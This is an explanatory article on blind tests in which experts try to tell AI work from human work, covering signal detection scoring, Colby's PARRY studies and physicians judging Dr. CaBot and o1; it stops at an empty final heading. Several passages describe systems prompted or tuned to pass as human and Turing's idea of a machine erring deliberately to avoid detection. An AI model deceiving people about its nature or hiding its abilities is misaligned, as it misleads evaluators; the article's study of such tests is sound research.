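# Blind tests in which experts try to tell AI work from human work, as a measure of AI capability

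## How a discrimination study works and how its results are scored

In an expert discrimination study, specialists review unlabeled items, some made by AI systems and some by human professionals, and judge which are which. Researchers have run such tests on radiology reports, research abstracts, poems, translations, application essays and computer code. People also use the results to measure AI capability, reasoning that if specialists do no better than chance, the AI must be working at the specialists' level.

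Results vary widely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026, with judges ranging from children to surgeons. Most results were near 50%, but in one study 20 university instructors had a 28% chance of spotting a machine translation, and in another the only two judges, both expert poets, picked out the AI poem. The spread comes partly from the work and the judges, and partly from how the researchers asked the question and counted the answers.

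### The procedure

Researchers begin with a task that a professional and an AI system can both do, such as writing an abstract for a given set of results. They collect human work on it, either existing pieces or new ones, and give the AI the same task. The results can depend a good deal on which model they use, how much the prompt tells it, whether the prompt asks it to sound human, and whether somebody discards weak outputs before the judges see them. Next they remove names, dates and anything else that would reveal the source, shuffle the items and recruit judges. In an expert study the judges are domain experts, meaning people trained in the subject of the work, such as physicians or poets. They may or may not know AI writing well.

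The judges may then see one item at a time and label it "AI" or "human", pick the AI item from a pair containing one of each (a paired choice), or rate each item on a scale from "certainly human" to "certainly AI". Finally, the researchers compare the answers with the items' true sources.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, used this design with more than 3,800 ordinary people as judges instead of specialists. Human participants and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, answered questions about short stories whose plots depend on deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each judge read a story with two answers, one by a person and one by a model. Some judges were asked to pick the model's answer and others the person's, and all of them wrote down what guided their choice.

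### From Turing's game to expert judges

The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would now go wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, so a machine could fulfil the forecast even if interrogators identified it correctly in most games.

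Turing changed the set-up in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*. In this version, a jury replaces the single interrogator and judges many times, and sometimes the witness really is a man. This is close to the format in which judges now see one item at a time. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing also told listeners that he did not want to define thinking, and that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human.

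Turing did not want specialist judges, at least not in computing. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives two reasons. Turing expected experts to explain away a machine's success, since people seldom see intelligence in something whose workings they can predict. He was also interested in a change in public opinion, which only ordinary judges could show.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who built early "expert systems" for fields such as medicine, argued in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003) that Turing's game mostly measures breadth, and he proposed a version that tests the quality of reasoning. One player is a computer and the other is a member of the US National Academies in a field such as astrophysics. The judge, another Academy member from the same field, sets problems and asks for explanations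 and theories, as one might with a colleague. The computer passes if the judge cannot pick out the human colleague "at better than chance level". Feigenbaum suggested three fields and would have counted the challenge as met if the computer passed in just one. Because the computer passes whenever the judge fails to find a difference, a contest with few rounds is easier to pass than a long one.

Most present-day studies keep Feigenbaum's expert judges but drop the conversation, so the judge gets a finished abstract or poem and cannot question its author. Turing gave some weight to questioning. His 1950 paper compares the game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

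These studies have wider interest because people infer from them that if judges who know the subject cannot tell the AI's work from a professional's, the AI's work is as good. Ramos's review includes an example, a 2025 study in which six judges, a mix of recreational athletes and experienced coaches, assessed who had written half-marathon training plans. From these judgments about authorship, the study drew a conclusion about quality, that AI output had reached a level at which even professional coaches often could not tell whether a human expert had written the plan.

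Zhao and colleagues point out that a low score has two possible explanations. The two sets of texts may not differ in any way that would help the judges, in which case nobody could do better, or they may differ in ways the judges miss. To test this, they trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, typing errors, repetition and punctuation. It separated the human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. The human judges did better than chance but much worse than the statistical model, so much of their difficulty came from missing differences that were there. Specialists judging work in their own field might miss less, but a low score from them would have the same two possible explanations.

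### Counting the answers

When judges see one item at a time, each judgment falls into one of four categories. The figures below come from *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, in which readers made 320 judgments, half on specialists' answers and half on chatbots' answers.

| | Reader answered "AI" | Reader answered "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 112 (hits) | 48 (misses) | 160 |
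| Specialist wrote it | 6 (false alarms) | 154 (correct rejections) | 160 |

The hit rate is the share of AI items that judges call AI, here 112 of 160, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of human items that judges call AI, here 6 of 160, or just under 4%. Both rates are needed to measure how well judges can tell AI work from human work. A second group of readers could also call 70% of the chatbot answers AI, but if they called 70% of the specialists' answers AI too, they would have no ability to tell them apart.

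Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct, here 266 of 320, or 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct on AI items (70%) and the share correct on human items (96%), which is also 83% because the two groups are the same size. The two measures can differ when the groups are unequal. A judge who answers "AI" for every item in a set of 80 AI items and 20 human ones has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of items that are AI-made.

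The retina readers also favoured one answer, choosing "human" 202 times out of 320. This tendency to favour one answer whatever the item is called response bias, and it need not come from poor eyesight or ignorance. Someone who thinks it worse to accuse a colleague than to miss a chatbot will lean towards "human" on purpose. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes an older example from radiology. In the 1940s radiologists were alarmed to find that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because some of them needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

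Psychologists separate skill from leaning with signal detection theory, which Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes as a framework for decisions that rest on noisy, imperfect evidence. In the present case, the theory starts from the assumption that each text gives the judge an impression of "AI-ness" of some strength. AI texts give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, and those from the two kinds of text overlap. The judge sets a threshold and answers "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from AI texts and from human texts, in units of standard deviation:

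$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(95%) about 1.64. A judge with equal hit and false-alarm rates has a d′ of zero, whatever those rates are. The usual measure of response bias is c, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

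$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

A negative c is a leaning towards "AI", a positive c a leaning towards "human". For the retina readers d′ comes to about 2.3 and c to about +0.6: good separation, with a marked reluctance to answer "AI". (In medical papers "sensitivity" usually means something different, the share of positive cases that a test finds. The retina paper gives a sensitivity of 96.2%, which is the share of human answers that readers recognised as human.)

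Suppose two judges each read 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, one at a time. Judge A labels 70 of the AI texts and 30 of the human texts as AI. Judge B, who is more suspicious, labels 95 of the AI texts and 65 of the human texts as AI.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| c | 0 | −1.02 |
| Expected score in a paired choice | 77% | 81% |

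Judge A has the higher accuracy, but judge B has the higher d′, meaning that B's impressions of the two kinds of text are further apart. B is less accurate because B answers "AI" on little evidence and so mislabels about two thirds of the human texts. If B kept the same impressions but moved the threshold for answering "AI" to the midpoint between the two kinds of text, B would get about 74% right, more than A.

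B's higher d′ is only weak evidence of greater skill. The formula for d′ assumes that the impressions from both kinds of text follow bell curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that checking this requires ratings on a scale, not just "AI" or "human" answers. A′, an older measure that doesn't assume bell curves, gives 0.79 for both judges. With 200 texts per judge, a gap of 0.2 in d′ could also easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that A and B have about the same skill, and that A's five-point lead in accuracy comes from B's tendency to favor one answer.

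Pooling A's and B's answers gives a hit rate of 82.5%, a false-alarm rate of 47.5% and a d′ of about 1.0, lower than either judge's own d′. Stanislaw and Todorov accept pooling only when judges have similar sensitivity and bias. Most of the studies in Ramos's review nevertheless published only the percentage correct across all judgments, with no results for individual judges.

The distinction helps when comparing judges before and after some change. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), analysts saw 50 AI images and only 7 real ones during their training. Their accuracy rose afterwards, but the imbalance might simply have taught them to answer "AI" more often. The researchers therefore computed d′ and c from the answers before and after training to see whether the analysts had become better at telling the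 images apart or just more inclined to answer "AI".

The formula gives no finite d′ for a judge with no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study in which people guessed whether their online teammates were AI, applied this correction. It also let people answer "not sure" and left those answers out of the calculation, so its d′ covers only definite guesses.

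Chance level is 50% for a paired choice and for balanced accuracy, and zero for d′. A score well below chance differs from a score at chance because it implies that the judges noticed a difference but attached the wrong label to it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's three-player game with five-minute conversations. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of those games. The same thing happened when Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4 to pick the human answer. Its d′ was −1.11 because it labelled longer answers as human, although most of them were AI-written.

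### One item at a time or two side by side

The last row of the table for judges A and B needs explaining, since nothing about the judges has changed except the format. In a paired choice the judge needs no threshold and simply picks the text that gives the stronger impression of AI. The difference between the two impressions is d′ on average. Each impression brings its own noise, and for two independent impressions the standard deviation of the difference is √2. The expected share of correct choices is therefore

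$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. For judge A that is Φ(0.74), or about 77%. So a paper that reports 77% from paired choices and a paper that reports 70% from single items may be describing judges of exactly equal skill. Going the other way, 70% in a paired choice corresponds to about 64% on single items for a judge with no bias.

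The √2 conversion is an estimate. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that experiments on simple detection confirm it but that it sometimes fails when the task is to tell two kinds of thing apart. Separating AI prose from human prose looks more like that kind of task. The wording of the question can also change the score. "Pick the AI answer" and "pick the human answer" are logically the same request when there is one of each, but in the GPT-5 round of the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, human judges had a d′ of 0.77 with the AI wording and 0.27 with the human wording.

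Studies also differ in genre, language, model and judges. The review of earlier work in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* describes existing studies as "incomparable in almost every aspect". That may be a little strong, because d′ removes one source of confusion when a study reports both rates. But comparing bare percentages from two studies gives only weak evidence that one AI system, or one profession, did better.

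### Who made it, which is better, and is it correct

In a discrimination study, experts judge whether an AI or a human professional made a piece of work. Readers of the results often want to know whether the AI's work is correct or better than the professional's, but the answers to all three questions can differ.

Some researchers ask judges to evaluate the work as well as identify its source. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, medical and humanities experts did both. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) also measures detection and preference separately. In several of the studies of application statements and manuscripts that Ramos reviewed, evaluators mistook AI documents for human ones and thought them better written. Judges who consistently prefer one group of texts can evidently see a difference between the groups, even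 if they do not know that it is a difference between AI and human authors.

A machine could also fail a discrimination study by a wide margin because it is much better than the experts. Feigenbaum remarked that such a machine would be easy to pick out, since it would produce solutions and theories that no human had reached. He considered it a greater achievement than a machine that passes.

Some studies that measure quality also ask graders to identify the source of each answer. Graders score human and AI answers without labels, then guess which were which. This blinding check shows whether a grader's opinion of AI could have influenced the scores. The grades measure how good the AI is, and a guess rate near chance supports their fairness.

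Establishing whether work is correct requires evidence beyond the judge's impression, such as the patient's eventual diagnosis, a repeated experiment or a program that runs. In an example from Turing's paper, the interrogator asks the hidden witness to add 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing later explains that a machine in the game would make mistakes deliberately, because an interrogator could otherwise identify it by its accuracy in arithmetic.

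## Psychiatrists judging the PARRY program in 1972

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist in Stanford University's computer science department, and his colleagues built PARRY around 1971 as a working theory of paranoia. The program simulated a paranoid patient. It did not need the deliberate mistakes that Turing's machine would make, because it made many real ones, which psychiatrists often took for symptoms. To test the simulation, Colby and his colleagues had psychiatrists interview it, and later they asked other experts to tell it apart from a real patient. This was one of the earliest studies of its kind, and it is easy to read too much into the result.

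### How PARRY chose its replies

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how the program worked. The interviewer typed one sentence or question at a time in ordinary English. The program compared it with stored word patterns and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent sentences included insults ("You are mentally ill"), talk of constraint ("You belong in a hospital") and threats, even indirect ones such as asking whether the Mafia knew where the patient was.

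The class of the input sentence changed three numbers, which Colby's group labelled fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a threat raised fear, and either one raised mistrust. A friendly or neutral sentence lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made reply from one of its lists, depending on the class of the input, the topic, the topics already covered and the three numbers. For example, if anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, the reply came from a list of hostile counter-attacks such as "Do you know what you are doing?" If the program recognised nothing in the input, it replied with a question like "What do you mean?", continued the same topic or introduced a new one.

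PARRY therefore composed no sentences of its own and could only match questions to stored patterns. It came in two versions. The strong version had a delusion about the Mafia and its three numbers rose quickly, while the weak version only hinted at suspicion.

### Rating the interviews for paranoia

Colby's group ran two studies on one set of interviews. In the first, nobody was asked to identify the computer. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971), an early version of an article published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1972, describes the set-up. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospitalised paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. The computer stored each message and typed it out at an even speed, so typing rhythm did not reveal whether a person or the program was replying. Colby sat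 with the patients and typed for those who could not. A colleague retyped psychiatrists' messages to PARRY that contained spelling errors, because the program could not handle misspellings.

The psychiatrists knew that a computer carried the messages, but not that one of the "patients" might be a program. After each reply, they rated its paranoia from 0 to 9 and recorded their reasons on tape. The researchers then mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists picked at random from a professional directory. Each received an interview with PARRY, one with a paranoid patient and one with a patient who was not paranoid. The 33 who returned complete ratings gave almost all zeros to the interviews with patients who were not paranoid, so they were not calling every teletyped interview paranoid.

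That made 41 comparisons between PARRY and a paranoid patient, 8 from interviewers and 33 from readers. PARRY got the higher final rating in 15 and the patient in 20, with 6 ties. Colby and colleagues took this nearly even split as support for the simulation. The picture is different when the two versions are separated:

| | PARRY rated more paranoid | Tied | Patient rated more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
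| Strong version | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak version | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

Most psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patient and the weak version as less. The even total comes from adding these two opposite results. Colby and colleagues reported the split and were pleased with it, since it meant they could adjust the program's severity. That control counts in favour of PARRY as a model of paranoia, but the split is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychiatrists' ratings did not distinguish PARRY from a patient.

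### Asking which one was the computer

For the second study, Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, again chosen at random. Each pair contained one interview with PARRY and one with a patient, both conducted by the same interviewer. This time the researchers told the psychiatrists that one interviewee in each pair was a computer and asked them to identify it. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right.

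To address the possible objection that psychiatrists know patients but not computers, Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right.

These numbers are small. For the psychiatrists, Colby and Hilf give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 66%. The upper end corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, so the test could have missed a modest ability to spot the program. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which psychiatrists replied. All of them read from the same eight pairs of interviews. *Validation* (1974), Colby's draft of a chapter for a book on PARRY, reports that only three patients supplied the human interviews. One patient supplied six of the eight, so the judges were largely trying to tell PARRY from one person.

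Nobody had questioned PARRY with the aim of exposing it. Colby and Hilf deliberately didn't tell the interviewers that a program might be involved, because people who know this start trying to catch the program and stop conducting a psychiatric interview. That makes sense for studying paranoia, but it deprives judges in a discrimination study of their best tool, the follow-up question. Colby and Hilf wrote that the ideal judges would know both psychiatry and computing and would do the interviewing themselves, and that the 1971 program would fail such a test "because of its linguistic and conceptual limitations."

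Later accounts sometimes confuse the psychiatrists who conducted the interviews with the people who guessed which patient was the program. Sengers, in *Wallowing in the Quagmire of Language*, an essay on PARRY, writes that the interviewing psychiatrists made the guesses themselves. In the reports by Colby's group, the guesses came from people who read interviews conducted by others.

### A program that replied at random

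Colby's own group then ran the most useful experiment of the series. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes a version of PARRY that kept only the list of sentences and printed one at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the group sent the transcripts, each paired with a patient's interview, to 200 other psychiatrists. Sixty-nine answered the question about the computer.

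| Judges | Program | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | Random version | 69 | 34 (49%) |

So a program that ignored the questions did as well as PARRY. Colby wrote in *Validation* that when such a poor model can pass a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak."

The judges did notice, though, that one of the two interviews was much stranger than the other, but they could not tell whether the strangeness came from a machine or from a very ill person. Colby and Hilf had also asked the readers of the random transcripts to rate both "patients" on scales that psychiatrists commonly use. The random version averaged 5.94 out of 9 for thought disorder, compared with 2.99 for the real patients, and the gap in bizarreness was about as wide.

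Ratings also distinguished the ordinary PARRY from the patients. Colby and Hilf approached another 400 psychiatrists and had each judge rate four of twelve qualities. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, while the patients scored higher on delusions (3.06 against 1.51). The other five qualities, including fear and depression, showed no significant difference. PARRY's score for failing to understand language was not significantly better than that of the random version, which made no use of the interviewer's words. The groups were small, with about 25 judges for the random version, so a real difference could have been missed, but it is unlikely to have been obvious to readers.

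Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which is the machine tells a model-builder almost nothing, because the answer does not show what needs fixing. Ratings were more useful because they showed that language comprehension needed work, and the group set about improving it. In 1979 Heiser, Colby and colleagues returned to the guessing test in *Can psychiatrists distinguish a computer simulation of paranoia from the real thing?*, published in the *Journal of Psychiatric Research*. The paper's subtitle is about the limitations of Turing-like tests as measures of whether a simulation is adequate, a position Colby had already reached in 1974.

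### Failures that looked like symptoms

The tape recordings from the first study show how a psychiatrist could explain away PARRY's mistakes. One psychiatrist, interviewing the strong version, asked "How do you mean?" and got the reply "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense. The psychiatrist blamed the question, saying that it "didn't work too well." Later the same interviewer typed a long, winding question about the patient's contact with the underworld, and PARRY replied, "I try to avoid the underworld." The psychiatrist said that this "definitely feels paranoid" and remarked that the patient had avoided a direct answer. PARRY's next reply did not follow from the question. The psychiatrist noticed, and suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer.

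Sengers argues that PARRY evaded the question about the underworld because the question was too long for the program to process and the programmers had not written any detailed answers for it to print. On this view, much of PARRY's realism came from its weak handling of language rather than from Colby's theory of paranoia. Colby's group had also seen clinicians mistake the program's failures for symptoms. Three clinicians who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage rather than paranoia, and Colby and colleagues traced the diagnosis to irrelevant replies that the program gave when it had not understood.

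These interviewers believed they were talking to patients, so it was natural for them to look for a medical explanation. The 69 judges of the random version knew that one of each pair was a computer, but they still did no better than chance.

Imitating a paranoid patient made the test much easier for PARRY. A doctor who interviews such a patient expects evasions, repeated complaints, sudden changes of subject and questions thrown back at the interviewer. A pattern-matching program produces the same behavior when it finds no match. PARRY printed "What do you mean?" when it had no better reply, and that line suits a suspicious man. The program would probably have looked broken within a few exchanges if it had played a surgeon explaining an operation. A near-chance result is weak evidence of ability when incompetence is part of the role, and PARRY's judges were at chance even though the program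 could do almost nothing besides play this one.

PARRY also did not have to resemble real patients perfectly. Sengers argues that the program resembled the psychiatrists' idea of a paranoid patient more than it resembled real ones. The ratings partly support this, since PARRY seemed more suspicious and mistrustful than the patients. But the patients seemed more deluded, which counts against the argument because delusions are surely part of the stereotype.

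Pressing PARRY on practical matters could expose it as a program. Sengers repeats an exchange, published by a critic named Kochen, in which the interviewer asked whether the patient would be able to pay rent and buy food after leaving hospital, and PARRY replied that it was about eight o'clock.

### The objections, and what Colby claimed

By 1974, people had interviewed versions of PARRY thousands of times over the ARPA network, a forerunner of the internet, and critics had many complaints. In *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, Colby (1974) answered the ones he thought serious.

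Some critics called the program a conjurer's trick, because it answered a few questions well and people assumed there was much more behind the answers. Colby largely accepted the facts. He wrote that PARRY modelled being paranoid, being a patient and being a person, and that it did reasonably well at the first two but failed at the third because it knew too little. He argued that this did not invalidate the model, since any model leaves things out. He also gave up the guessing test as a standard, because nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype, so "almost anything is accepted as being human."

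Another objection was that the paranoia lay entirely in the canned sentences, which would make the theory behind the program unnecessary. Colby called this criticism weighty. He answered that the random version used the same sentences, yet psychiatrists rated it far higher for thought disorder than the real PARRY (5.94 against 3.78, with the patients at 2.99). So the rules for choosing a sentence did affect the ratings. But they made no visible difference to whether judges could pick out the computer, and the critics were right on that point, since the sentences and the setting were enough to keep judges from identifying it.

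Colby conceded that similar behaviour does not prove similar inner mechanisms, and called the point a truism. He answered the complaint that the tests were too easy by saying that the group now compared each version of PARRY with the last, and that a newer version had improved slightly on language comprehension. The older version had scored 5.25 out of 9 on that measure, compared with 7.42 for the patients. He agreed that stronger tests were needed and asked his readers to suggest some.

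## Physicians judging diagnostic reasoning

PARRY could do very little, and its judges still scored at chance. Some fifty years later, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital, asked physicians to judge the diagnostic work of far more capable programs. The physicians scored well below 50%. In one study, five physicians were right 26% of the time. In another, by a team with many of the same members, two physicians were right 15% and 3% of the time. The five physicians scored low because they usually chose the wrong label, while the physician who scored 15% seldom guessed but was nearly always right when guessing.

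### How Dr. CaBot writes a diagnostic discussion

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and its predecessor have published difficult cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. An expert, usually one not involved in the patient's care, receives a summary of the case and gives a differential diagnosis, an explanation of which diseases could account for the case and which is most likely. The expert presents it to a live audience and then writes it up, and the published case ends with the actual diagnosis.

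*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a program that takes the expert's place. It is named after Richard Cabot, the physician who started the series. The program runs on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and receives only the case summary. It compares that summary with more than 6,000 earlier ones and finds the two most similar, normally from within two years of the case. It then gives o3 the experts' discussions of those two cases and tells it to copy their style. The model can search about 1.6 million medical journal abstracts up to 25 times before it writes the final text.

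The researchers also worked to remove signs of AI authorship. They revised the program in response to physicians' comments so that it would sound more like an expert. Their prompts discouraged bullet points and told the model to leave out introductions and conclusions, which the published discussions lack. For the comparison with human experts, they dropped cases in which the expert already knew the diagnosis, drew figures or tables, or used tools that the program lacked. Some of these exclusions make the comparison fairer, but they also remove clues to authorship. The result therefore applies to a system tuned to pass for a particular kind of author, and o3 answering a plain request might have been much easier to spot.

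### Sixteen right out of 62

The judges were five internal medicine physicians, two fully qualified and three still in specialist training. They read discussions of 27 cases published since 2023, which were less likely to have been in o3's training data. For each case they received the published expert's discussion and CaBot's, without labels, and had to say which was which. Buckley and colleagues report that the physicians were right in 16 of 62 trials (26%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 38%), and write that physicians "struggle to distinguish" the two and that AI presentations are "often indistinguishable from human work."

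The figure of 62 probably counts every decision twice. A judge who labels one text in a pair as the AI's also labels the other as human, so each pair yields two labels but one decision. The same study's quality ratings covered 22 cases in 44 trials, and 44 texts were rated, so a trial seems to mean one text. That would make 31 decisions about pairs, with some cases judged more than once. The physicians were right in 8, wrong in 22 and unsure in one, which is counted as a mistake in the 26%.

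Halving the count from 62 independent trials to 31 widens the interval to roughly 14% to 43%. Pure guessing would give a result this lopsided, in either direction, about once in 90 attempts with 31 trials, compared with about once in 5,700 with 62. The result with 31 trials is still quite strong evidence against guessing.

But the 31 decisions came from only five people. A physician with a fixed idea of what AI prose looks like will apply it to every pair, so six decisions by one person may amount to little more than a single opinion. If each of the five had picked a rule at random, with an even chance that it was wrong, four or more would have picked a wrong rule about one time in five. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these physicians responded to a real difference between the texts, but much weaker evidence that other physicians would misread it in the same way.

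### Below chance is not the same as unable to tell

The physicians were wrong about 22 of the 30 pairs, so they must have been responding to some difference between CaBot's texts and the experts'. Reversing all their answers would have given a score of 73%. Their actual score corresponds to a d′ of about −0.9, which is as far from zero as the d′ of a judge who gets 73% of pairs right.

Psychologists use similar reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss or a sensory deficit. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the examinee must choose between a correct and an incorrect option. People with a real impairment score around chance, while people who are faking avoid the correct option and score below chance, which requires knowing which option is correct. The physicians were not faking,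 but their score also depended on information about which text was which, and they misinterpreted it.

The GPT-4.5 result in Turing's three-player game has been described in the same loose way. Cameron Jones, who ran the experiment with Benjamin Bergen, wrote on X that people were "no better than chance" at telling GPT-4.5 from humans, in a post that Live Science quoted. This is literally true, but the interrogators did much worse than chance, as Jones made clear in his next sentence.

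The physicians' score of 26% is better evidence than a score of 50% would be that a physician would take CaBot's discussion for an expert's. But "indistinguishable" is the wrong word, because the physicians would have scored 50% if CaBot had imitated the published experts perfectly. CaBot's texts differed from the experts' texts, and the physicians took the difference as a sign of human authorship.

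### What the physicians were responding to

Buckley and colleagues collected physicians' reasons for their choices. One physician called the human expert's text "crazy verbose and really hard to follow" and would have been shocked to learn that a colleague had written it. This judge expected AI prose to be wordy and muddled.

Four physicians also scored both discussions of 22 cases from 1 to 5 on overall quality, how well the text justified the diagnosis, its citations and how engaging it would be for learners. They rated CaBot consistently higher on all four. A reader who assumes that the text they prefer is the human one will mislabel most of these pairs.

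An experiment with ordinary readers shows this habit. For *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was easier to read and which was human. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. Among those who did not, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times higher when the reader had found the human passage easier, which means people tended to call the easier passage human. With feedback, the odds were only about 3.4 times higher.

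Feedback also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 65%. Without it, several participants were repeatedly wrong, which Milička and colleagues attribute to a flawed strategy that nothing had prompted them to drop. Readers without feedback also did worse the more confident they were, and their most confident answers were right less than half the time. These readers were mostly students and graduates, not physicians judging work in their own field, so the comparison with CaBot's judges is only suggestive. If CaBot's judges were making the same mistake, a few labelled examples might have raised their score a lot, and their original score would be weak evidence of how closely CaBot's work resembles an expert's.

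The physicians' wrong guesses also complicate the quality ratings. Hiding the source protects grades from opinions about AI only if graders' beliefs about the source are unrelated to the truth. Here the physicians mostly believed that CaBot's texts were human and that the human texts were AI, so any prejudice against AI would have lowered the human experts' marks. The physicians may instead have preferred CaBot's text first and then decided that it was human. The published results can't separate these two explanations, so the ratings are weaker evidence for CaBot's quality than they would be from graders with no idea who wrote what.

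Diagnostic accuracy can be measured without relying on anyone's impression. For cases from the 2000s and 2010s, o3 reached the final diagnosis 87% of the time and the published experts 86%. The model may have seen some of those cases in training, although Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer ones. If the two were about equally accurate, the physicians probably preferred CaBot more for how it explained its reasoning than for better diagnoses.

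### Guessing the source as a check on grading

The other study used source guessing for a different purpose. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o with two experienced internists on 79 real emergency patients at Beth Israel. *Science* published the paper in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), with 76 patients.

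The models and the internists received the same written records from three stages of each patient's visit: the nurse's first assessment (triage), the emergency physician's examination, and admission to a ward or intensive care. They each produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses at every stage. Two other physicians, both co-authors, graded the lists after reviewing every patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to determine the true diagnosis.

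Before grading, the researchers removed nearly everything that could reveal an author's style. They used software to extract the disease names, had a locally run language model spell out abbreviations, and cut each list to at most five entries. An emergency physician compared 100 of the stripped lists with the originals and found one error, a list of diagnoses that had turned into a list of follow-up tests. The graders therefore saw only a few disease names in order, whereas CaBot's judges read full discussions. After scoring each list, the graders guessed whether a human or a model had produced it, or answered "can't tell".

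This blinding check provides almost no evidence about whether o1 writes or reasons like a physician, because the researchers had deliberately removed most of the clues a judge could have used.

Both versions of the paper state that blinding succeeded. In the preprint, one grader was right about 14.8% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.5%. The other was right about 2.7% and answered "can't tell" for 84.6%. If each pair of percentages refers to the same set of lists, the first grader guessed on 16.5% of them and was right about nine times in ten. The second guessed on 15.4% and was right less than one time in five, which looks like the same reversal as in the CaBot study.

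That reversal is absent from the *Science* version. Grader 1's figures are almost unchanged, at 15.2% right and 83.6% "can't tell". Grader 2 was right on 3.1% of the lists and answered "can't tell" on 94.4%, so this grader guessed on only 5.6% and was right in slightly more than half of those guesses. Dropping three patients cannot explain grader 2's change, because the number of "can't tell" answers rose from about 800 in the preprint (84.6% of 945 lists) to about 860 in *Science* (94.4% of 911). The preprint's 84.6% may be a misprint for 94.6%, which would also make grader 2 right in half of the guesses.

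Grader 1's accuracy is harder to explain away. Half of the lists came from models, so random guessing would have been right about half the time, but grader 1 was right in roughly 140 of 150 guesses. Something in about one list in six revealed its source to this grader, but Brodeur and colleagues do not say what. It may have been the length of the list or how specific its entries were, since the stripping procedure would not have removed either clue.

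### What "can't tell" conceals

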